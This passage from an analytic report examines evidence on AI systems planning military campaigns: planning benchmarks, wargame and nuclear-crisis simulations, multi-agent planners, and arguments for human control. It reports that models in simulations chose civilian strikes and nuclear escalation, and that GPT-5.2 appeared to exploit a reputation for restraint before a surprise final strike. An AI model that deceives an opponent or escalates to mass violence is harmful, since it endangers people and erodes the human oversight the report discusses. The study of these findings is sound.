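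Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items, and another AI model used them to grade the briefs. Of these items, 1,100 describe something a sound brief should contain. The other 157 describe a particular mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Required points carry a weight of 9, 5 or 2 according to their importance, and mistakes cost 5 or 9. The score is:

(weight of required points present − penalties for mistakes made) ÷ total weight of required points

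Suppose a brief about landing supplies earns 9 points for covering the port's capacity, 5 for the host government's consent and 2 for the tides, and loses 9 for treating a rumour of mines as confirmed. A brief that covers capacity and consent and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.88. One that covers all three topics but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items right and a score of 0.57. The weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, got 38% and 0.30. Avoiding a mistake counts as getting an item right, so a blank response would get about 12%. GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, came fifth with 53%. With only ten crises, the margin of error on each score is about 0.08 either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

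### What the briefs left out

Models passed 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that involved combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgment no document contained. These rates pool sixteen of the twenty models, and each model showed the same decline.

Results also varied by part of the brief. Models passed 72% of the items on constraints, meaning what the force must or must not do. They passed 38% of the items on decision points, which set out when and where the commander will have to choose. The lowest rate, 31%, was for the commander's information requirements, the facts a commander needs before making those choices.

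In one of the crises, Gulf Guardian, the United States declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, after Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution. A table in one document names seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that part of the document three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". The citations would pass a check, but an officer using the brief would not know which embassies to call. The brief lost the item's 5 points but received no penalty, because it had made no listed mistake. Another of the model's briefs on the crisis named all seven governments, so the model could find the answer and fit it within the word limit.

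The same brief did not explain a harder point, which was how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government. It contained the necessary facts but left them unconnected, listing the government's weaknesses in one section and calling for the release of evidence of the killings in another. It also included a question about whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but did not link it to the recommendation that the answer should inform.

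Judging by keywords in the grading model's explanations, 60% of the failures on required points were omissions and under 2% were false or unsupported statements. Another 28% did not fit any category. This split is partly a result of the test's design, because a brief can fail a required point just by not mentioning it, while many false statements are counted separately, under a list of mistakes. Models made an average of three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, about two of them in the most serious class.

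Omissions are hard to catch with software. A checking program could have detected that the governments were missing only if someone had already listed them as necessary, and deciding what belongs on such a list is a large part of mission analysis.

### How far to trust the scores

MA-Bench does not show whether people would do better. Four trained military planners graded a sample of the briefs but wrote none, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Like the models, a human staff might find judgments harder than stated facts, and might miss two-fifths of what the experts wanted.

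The experts who wrote the items also had material that the models never saw, including documents that a staff produces after mission analysis, such as the finished list of the commander's information requirements. Models did worst on the part of the brief that covered those requirements. Some items may therefore reflect one staff's reasonable choices where another staff would have made different ones.

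The planners who graded the sample often disagreed about whether a brief had satisfied an item. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.42, and they split two to two on 26 of 190 judgments. On the rest, the grading model agreed with the majority 78% of the time, which made it about as consistent with the planners as they were with one another. It agreed on only 64% of the most serious mistakes, so the count of mistakes per brief is less reliable than the results on required points.

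A single prompt with a word limit is also a hard test. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs, and the researchers cut the excess before grading. Without the limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, the highest of any model, and scores rose by about 0.10 on average across models. Models could therefore produce more correct content than they fitted into a brief of normal length, so part of their failure was choosing poorly what to include.

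The word limit does not explain everything. GPT-6 Astra used an average of only 2,333 of the 3,000 words allowed. Briefs that stayed within the limit passed just 28% of the items on information requirements and 36% of those on decision points, so models were weak at looking ahead even when they had room to spare. This might be because those parts of a brief often require inference. The published tables break down results by type of reasoning and by part of the brief, but not by both at once. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released every verdict, so other researchers could separate the effects.

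More reasoning did not consistently improve scores. In tests of five models, changing the reasoning effort setting moved scores by at most 0.08, sometimes downwards. GPT-6 Astra used about 150 times as many reasoning tokens at the high setting as at the low one, but its score rose only from 0.459 to 0.467. This may be because extra reasoning helps a model check the points it has thought of, but not find the ones it has missed.

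A commercial model's content filter may also block the work. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off all its briefs on one crisis and four of five on another.

Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells military planning systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US defence contracts and projects, including the company's work on Thunderforge, a platform for planning across a whole theatre of war, and Defense LLaMA, a model that drafts courses of action through Donovan, the product from the Taiwan exercise. Scale AI builds systems around language models, so it benefits if buyers believe that a model alone isn't enough. The twenty systems it tested include none of its own products. Outsiders can check the result against the released documents, items and graded briefs, which makes it easier to trust.

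### Early crisis simulations

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play the leaders of invented nations in a crisis. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes these escalations as sudden and without any reliable pattern.

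Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their choices when the scenario was worded differently, and failed to account for differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that models "can be" more aggressive.

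This is one of the few crisis studies with a human baseline, but a difference from experts isn't necessarily an error. Nobody knows the right answer to an imaginary crisis, and the experts may have been too cautious. The insensitivity to the opponent is a more direct weakness, because a plan made without regard to the opponent will fail against some enemies. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they provide little evidence about what current models would do.

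Drinkall looked at how models' behaviour changed as a crisis went on in 90 simulated conflicts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to strike civilian targets. The average score on a scale of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The length of the run or the growing violence of the conflict may have caused the rise. Llama 3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5.

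### Nuclear games between newer models

Kenneth Payne, who wrote in 2021 that machines would make "limited strategists", tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, two players led opposing nuclear superpowers through a crisis over alliances, resources or a government's survival.

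On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

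| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 held back and lost when a game had no deadline, but played ruthlessly when time was running out. Payne concludes that a model which looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another. But there were few games. If deadlines made no difference, splits as lopsided as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each occur by chance about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change.

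No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing actions that were already extreme.

In one game, GPT-5.2 appeared to plan over a long horizon. It showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, learned to expect this. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack on military targets, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether the model intended to exploit its reputation for restraint or simply changed its behaviour when the deadline arrived. The models wrote down their reasoning on every turn, so a researcher could check whether GPT-5.2's earlier reasoning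 included a final strike.

The losing side's mistakes are relevant to premise 2. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini once wrote that an opponent's false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack, but just before the attack came, it predicted only a threat. These models detected signs of change but did not act on them. Human leaders have made the same error, and no people played these games, so the losses don't show that a person would have predicted better.

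A simulated opponent can reveal behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out, but not how often that behaviour would occur in a real crisis, because much depends on the designer's rules. In Payne's games, a player could win outright through nuclear escalation. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from the role rather than the model.

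### One question compared with a whole game

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running games. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and had eight models choose from a fixed list of responses. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

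In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, was also in Payne's study, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Repetition alone does not explain the difference, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only a little over a quarter of them. The scenarios and available actions differed, but the most likely explanation is that each side's moves led the other to escalate. If so, a model's answer to one question is a poor predictor of what it will do after ten rounds with an opponent.

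The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A staff that asked once would not know that a second attempt might produce the opposite advice. Asking several times would easily expose the problem, but someone would still have to choose between the answers. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency isn't a sign of good judgment.

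Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these. They recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios, which would show whether the experts' answers are any more consistent with one another than each model's own answers are.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined models' reasoning about a real war rather than a designed scenario. It gave them only the information available at each point in the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many parties. They first predicted rapid containment and later described escalation and exhaustion. For the three-month supply effort, this suggests a model may be more useful for estimating fuel shortages than for predicting whether a host government will keep its port open. However, the study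 tested forecasting and interpretation and did not require the models to plan.

### Adding a simulator and a checker

One way to catch plans that look sound but would fail is to test them in a simulator before anyone acts on them. COA-GPT, the plan-writing system from 2024, was an early attempt at this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that its developers gave it excerpts from military doctrine but judged its plans by the results of simulated fights, not by whether they met the doctrine's standards. A plan can win a simulated fight even if the staff has misunderstood the purpose of the operation.

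*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. One looks for routes, one estimates the likely success and losses on each, and one assigns aircraft and timings. A program then checks the plan against fixed rules and sends it back for repair if it breaks any. Kambhampati and colleagues had recommended the same combination, a language model with an external checker, for puzzles.

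Huang and colleagues report that the system improved mission success by 19.4%, a relative gain equal to 14 percentage points, as the success rate rose from 72% to 86%. The baseline was one language model that wrote the whole plan in a single step, and the opponent was simple. If each rate comes from 100 runs, the number in the paper's settings, the true gain could be from about 3 to 25 points. Average aircraft losses also fell, from 2.28 to 1.33 per run. Without the route-finding agent, the success rate dropped to 65%, so much of the benefit seems to come from searching for a good route.

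The simulator is a flat map on which bombers and fighters attack a defended command centre. A run lasts at most 20 seconds of simulated time, and the attackers can't change their plan once it starts. Like the Air Force's experiments, the result is therefore evidence about coordinating a short strike and doesn't show whether AI systems can plan over long horizons.

Huang and colleagues also tested the same plans against different opponents, and the results varied widely. In the easier scenario, plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time against defences run by the language model GLM-5, but only 48% of the time against those run by a model trained to predict the attackers' movements. Across both scenarios, the multi-agent system succeeded in 61% of runs against the trained opponent, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. A headquarters that tested its plans only against a weak simulated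 enemy would become confident in plans that a better enemy could defeat.

In one small comparison, human experts judged plans better than a language model did. Huang and colleagues had the model and the experts rank seven plans on paper, then ranked the plans by their results in the simulator. The experts' ranking differed from the simulated one only in the order of the top two plans. The model misplaced four of the seven, including one that it ranked fourth but that came sixth in the simulator. Seven plans are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that people may be better at judging plans even where machines write them faster.

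### Whether any test covers a whole campaign

None of these tests follows a model through a campaign in which it has to revise its plan as events unfold. MA-Bench ends with the brief, before anyone acts on it, and the simulated aircraft in Huang and colleagues' tests have to follow their plan to the end. Payne's games come closest, with up to 40 turns against an active opponent, but the models chose one action at a time from a fixed list and did not have to write or update a plan.

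Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that few public evaluations exist of systems that automate course-of-action planning from start to finish, because of security rules and commercial secrecy. Armed forces may have run longer tests without publishing them, but the public argument about using AI to plan campaigns must rely on tests of much shorter or narrower tasks.

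## Does a machine's limit justify a human role?

Proof that AI systems plan campaigns badly would not settle who should plan them. Writers on military AI give three reasons for keeping people involved: machines plan worse than people, somebody has to decide what matters, and somebody has to be accountable for the result. These reasons are easy to mix up. General Claude did so after DASH-2, when he wanted a human in the loop both to catch unworkable plans and to decide what was right.

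### Capability, judgment and responsibility

The capability reason works best as a practical rule. On MA-Bench, models passed only 38% of the items about the decisions a commander would face. Such a gap in a supply plan may go unnoticed until it is too late to send more ships. If an experienced planner fills such gaps, the staff should include one. People then keep the job for as long as they do it better than the machine. Airlines employed navigators on the same basis until instruments could do the work.

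Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to argue that machine learning has made statistical prediction cheaper and so raised the value of the good data and clear judgment needed to use it. Judgment here means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Good data and clear judgment may both be scarce in war, so they expect people to matter more as AI improves and militaries rely on it more.

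Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a force's main port will close. Sending all cargo through that port delivers 100 tonnes a day if it stays open and 30 if it closes. Splitting the cargo between two ports delivers 80 tonnes a day either way. Using the single port delivers more on average, 86 tonnes against 80. But if the force needs at least 70 tonnes a day to hold its position, using one port carries a 20% chance that it won't get enough, and the forecast doesn't determine whether that risk is worth taking.

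A better forecast might remove the problem, though. If the staff knew that the port would stay open, it would send everything there. But a commander who knows exactly how much fuel will arrive must still decide whether to send it to the advance or to a relief convoy for civilians. Better models would therefore settle some choices that now seem to require judgment, but not choices between competing aims.

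Responsibility is a separate matter from skill or values. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, but this one has no exception for machines that perform well. If an AI-written plan starves a town, a court cannot punish the software, and the survivors are entitled to know who approved the plan.

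### Is setting priorities beyond machines?

The judgment reason could mean that machines are unable to set priorities, or that they have no authority to. Further progress might solve a lack of ability, but not a lack of authority.

Denzel (2026) is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models in live campaign planning. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, he argues that campaigns fail because nobody chose between objectives the force could not achieve together, and seldom for lack of information. He writes that algorithms cannot decide what deserves priority. He also writes that an authority asserts priorities rather than discovering them in data, which is a claim about who has the right to choose, not about what algorithms can do.

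His evidence does not show that models are unable to rank objectives. The planners worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through the Maven Smart System. They used the models to describe the command's roles, which include military readiness, diplomacy and managing the alliance with Japan. Each description was tidy but broke down somewhere, "usually by subordinating one role while privileging another", which is a way of setting priorities. The planners then advised their commander to accept three separate roles rather than force them into a single order.

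That advice may well have been right. Denzel says it left the commander free to set priorities within each role. But the people declined to choose which role came first, a question the models did answer. His account is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that AI gives plans a false balance, since the models' plans here were lopsided.

He could reply that the models' rankings were by-products of neat writing and that nobody took responsibility for them. This is a good reply, but it rests on authority rather than ability. A clever lieutenant might also write an excellent ranking of the command's objectives, and it would bind nobody until the commander adopted it.

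The need for human authority justifies only a fairly small human role by itself, since a commander could state the aims and acceptable risks at the start and leave the machine to write the plan. Denzel makes the more practical point that this often won't work, because planners discover conflicts between aims only when they test a plan against its limits. A staff may not learn that it has to choose between the advance and the relief convoy until somebody adds up the fuel. If a model gives each of them half the fuel without reporting the conflict, the plan looks balanced and the commander never learns that there was a choice.

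He has seen staffs treat coherent recommendations from AI as if they were decisions. His remedy is to have the models produce several versions of a plan and to show the commander where each one fails. That is a sensible use of a tool that can draft plans with little effort, but the evidence for it is a participant's account of one headquarters, with no comparison staff working without AI. A trial could give some staffs a single polished plan and others several flawed ones, then count how many of the hidden conflicts each staff reported to its commander.

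### What responsibility asks of a person

US policy requires less human involvement than many people assume. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's requirements for defence against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive's 2023 revision, said he was "simply wrong".

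The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and ordered annual reviews to keep pace with AI capabilities. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available to outsiders. The annual reviews make it harder to separate responsibility from capability as reasons for a human role. If the level of human judgment considered appropriate can fall whenever machines improve, the requirement depends partly on the machines' limits.

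The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June, tries to define the human role more closely. It would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, however capable the AI became.

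None of this requires the responsible person to be better than the machine. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The Army therefore knew who had decided and why, which is valuable, but his responsibility did not prevent the mistake.

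Responsibility requires that the person could have decided otherwise. A commander who cannot find out why a plan sends everything through one port can take the blame for it, but has not controlled it. In practice, the commander needs enough time, enough information and the power to refuse. Meeting these needs will also mean giving up more sound plans as machines improve. If a future system produced sound plans 95% of the time, and commanders' changes brought that down to 92%, keeping people in charge would mean three fewer sound plans in every hundred. A democracy might accept that loss, but its leaders could no longer defend the human role by saying it improved the plans.

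Pentagon projects also do not always follow the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match those principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten approved posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but an armed force that does not monitor a system will struggle to hold anyone responsible for what the system does.

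### How well people plan at long range

The capability reason also depends on premise 4, that people do better than AI systems in long and unfamiliar situations. But people have a poor record at long-range forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

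Military staffs have their own difficulties, as the estimate before Mosul fell in 2014 showed. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of conclusions. Scale AI, which sells planning software, claims that US operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. The company gives no source for this on its website and has an interest in making the current process look slow.

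Bad forecasting does not always produce bad plans. A planner who knows she can't predict which port will close can use two ports, keep a reserve of fuel and set a date for reviewing the plan. Tetlock asked his experts only for predictions, so they couldn't take such precautions. People may therefore plan better than they forecast, though no study discussed so far has measured how much better over a campaign.

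AI forecasters have come close to the best human forecasters but have not clearly passed them. In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of predictions about real events, did better than the general public but worse than superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. The test began only in 2024, so those scores covered predictions reaching little more than a year ahead.

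If both people and machines predict events five years away little better than chance, the machine's limit is no reason to prefer a human forecast, and an AI company has no reason to prefer its own system's. Noticing early that a plan has gone wrong and changing it is still useful, but nobody has compared how well people and current AI systems do this over weeks or months.

### Campaigns and single engagements

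If people plan campaigns better than AI systems do, that is a reason for people to control campaigns, but it gives little support for requiring a person to approve a single engagement (one decision to attack one target). That decision may take seconds and involve few steps that depend on one another, so a system that loses track of a plan after three weeks could still handle it well. Weakness in novel situations is more relevant, since an unfamiliar decoy can fool a system in a second.

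The pressure to automate is strongest for these short decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that Ukrainian and Russian forces need three to six people to hit one target with a small piloted drone. Most of these drones also become useless if jamming cuts the link to the operator. A drone that can find and attack a target by itself needs fewer people and no link.

US doctrine has begun to move in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not release it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon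 official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical.

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. The team building it is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army. As Vincent points out, France went on to win the war. A side with cheap drones might likewise win many engagements even if its campaign makes no sense.

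The argument about long horizons is strongest for decision-support software that drafts a campaign, but US Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. It covers systems that select and attack targets, where the argument is weakest. *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to software that selects targets and directs weapons. One sentence in the paper is broader and would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might cover campaign planning. The paper's main definition would exclude campaign planning, because software that offers a commander campaign plans does not itself attack targets.

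Anyone who wants a person to approve each engagement therefore needs a different argument, and Ramos offers one. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. In ground fighting, he says, a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb, and AI computes but does not judge. But what the child is doing is a question of fact, and answering it is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms. Better sensors and models could improve the answer. Deciding how sure a soldier must be before firing does require judgment.

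Ramos believes the limit is structural and that more data will not remove it. But he concedes that AI comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome that day, which leaves room for doubt. He wants the machine to inform the decision and a person to make it. The need for a person to be responsible for the decision supports that position better than any permanent limit on what machines can recognise.

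### Short decisions with long consequences

Defenders of human control can reply that a quick decision may have lasting consequences. In 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Such a strike can drive away allies and prolong a war, and an argument based only on how long the decision took omits these effects.

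The reply is stronger when a force carries out many engagements, because an error rate that looks negligible for one drone can cause serious damage across a campaign. If one engagement in 10,000 had disastrous political consequences, a force that carried out 1,000 engagements a day would have a disaster every ten days on average.

But the reply supports having a human approve strikes only if that person can foresee the consequences. Ramos had been fighting for twenty hours when he gave his order and was in no position to weigh alliance politics, and neither is someone with five seconds to approve a strike. The people best placed to consider long-term consequences are those who have time to do so before the fighting starts. They can put schools on a no-strike list, decide how much doubt is acceptable near a town, and require a senior commander's approval for certain targets. A person who approves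 each strike could also miss a pattern across hundreds of them, such as a city losing its water supply one pumping station at a time.

Long-term consequences therefore justify firm human control over the limits of a campaign and over rare, grave decisions that leave time to think. Nuclear launch is the clearest example, and the Senate committee's draft treats it as one. For the thousands of quick engagements below that level, the case for having a human approve each one depends on whether that person prevents errors.

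### From slow staffs to machine planning

Some people agree that long plans fail but conclude that machines should do more of the planning. Scale AI argues that plans fail because people write them too slowly. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that the United States may not have even two days to plan in a war with China. They propose AI agents that run thousands of simulations overnight and update "living plans" as the battle changes. They consider commanders who review every piece of data a fatal bottleneck, and want them on the loop instead, setting strategic intent and directing the machines.

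The argument is right that if nobody can see far ahead, replanning is often better than trusting an old plan, and software replans quickly. A commander who sets the intent also keeps the authority that Denzel wants to protect. Denzel and Scale AI disagree about when the important choices appear. Scale AI expects the commander to state what matters before agents work out the rest, while Denzel expects planners to discover what they have to choose between as they do that work.

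Another problem is that running more simulations does not correct a mistake in the simulator. If a plan succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated runs, chance alone would move that figure by less than a percentage point either way. But if the simulator leaves out a 20% chance that the port closes, and a closure always makes the plan fail, the true success rate is 56%. Tadross and Jonker describe the simulations as "physics-based", which suits fuel and flying range better than a host government's decisions. Scale AI goes further in its white paper and says that fully developed agent systems "deliver every option". Its own researchers' results on MA-Bench make that hard to believe of current models, although the benchmark tested single models, not teams of agents.

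Scale AI sells what it recommends and would benefit directly, through its work on the Thunderforge planning platform, if the Pentagon agreed. Much of what it describes is also still to come. According to the post, agents "will be designed" to run the simulations.

As far as public accounts show, the planning tools that US forces used in 2026 did more modest work. *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record in March, and describes it as built for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions. Agent Network followed in June. War on the Rocks describes it as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems to produce options for commanders, while people select the targets. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its platform for general-purpose AI models, to help staff with document-heavy planning and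 logistics work.

None of these accounts describes software that plans a campaign and revises it over months. Denzel's experience in Japan comes closest, but there the models drafted options and planners chose among them. The accounts focus on speed and access, and do not report how often the options were sound.

The War on the Rocks essay proposes a "Machine Staff", which would give machines a smaller role than Scale AI wants but would still change headquarters substantially. AI would take over most of the work of producing information, such as each staff section's running estimate, a continually updated assessment of its part of the situation. Experienced officers would remain to question and coordinate the results and take responsibility for them. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder for an enemy to find. The essay recommends that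 the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first.

The proposal keeps officers partly for their ability to find a weak assumption in a polished plan, and partly because someone has to take responsibility for the risk. It also acknowledges dangers. A small staff may not cope with losing a section chief in a crisis, and officers who no longer plan without machines may be unable to when the network fails. An enemy could also use decoys and false signals to give the system false information, which a small staff would then process efficiently.

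Automating planning work could also leave the military short of experts. Today's experienced planners learned by preparing estimates and orders themselves, which is the work the machines would take over. A headquarters could rely on officers trained the old way for some years before anyone noticed a shortage. The pilot program should therefore test junior officers as well as the finished plans, and include days when the system is switched off and days when it is wrong.

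## Do people in the team catch what the machine misses?

Premise 5 of the argument is that a person teamed with the machine supplies what the machine lacks. When an AI system drafts a long plan, this mostly means finding the draft's mistakes before a commander approves it. No public experiment has measured how many errors a staff catches in such a plan. The nearest evidence comes from shorter tasks, where people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone.

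### What a reviewer of a long plan has to do

Suppose an AI system drafts a three-month supply plan and an officer has an afternoon to review it. Under the plan, fuel goes by ship to one port and then by truck to a forward depot. The stated figures are the easy part to check, because she can look up the port's capacity and count the trucks.

She also has to reconstruct the plan's assumptions, since it works only if certain things stay true for ninety days. For example, a contractor might own the port's cranes under a contract that runs out on day 40. If the draft never mentions cranes, she will find the problem only by working out what unloading a ship depends on, which the system has already failed to do.

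An officer reviewing a long-term plan has to judge consequences that nobody can see yet, such as whether the first order of spare engines is too small. Reviewing is also hard to learn because feedback comes late. If she overlooks the crane contract, she may have moved to another post by day 40 and may never hear of her mistake.

A false statement is easier to catch than an omission because it gives the reviewer something to check. If the draft doubles the port's real capacity, the reviewer can check the figure against the port survey. An empty box marked "cranes" on a form would show that something was missing, but a well-written paragraph can describe moving cargo from ship to truck without mentioning cranes and still seem complete. Most of the models' failures on MA-Bench's required points were omissions of this kind.

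Psychologists make a similar distinction about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a system's bad advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning. The crane contract would cause an error of omission, but the experiments below tested errors of commission. The claim that omissions are harder to catch is therefore an inference from how reviewing works, not an experimental result.

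### The game at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theater army staffs played a war game about the Pacific at the US Army War College. One team could use Donovan, the system from the Taiwan exercise, running on GPT-4o. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. But the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed it, still early in the game.

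Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into play. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say this deference delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. They call the effect anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their later judgments towards it.

The team did find the error, so the game doesn't show that people can't catch a machine's mistakes. But they found it only after play had begun, and in a real supply effort, a delay equivalent to those thirty minutes might last until the week the fuel runs short. The mistake was also an ordinary one. A staff checks resources in any plan, and the players didn't have to foresee a novel situation to catch it.

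This is one team's experience with a model from 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say how long a team without AI took to find flaws in its own plan, and people also anchor on their own first ideas. The game is a warning about what can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it does.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on AI advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

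People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But switching was often correct, so these figures measure reliance on the advice rather than mistakes.

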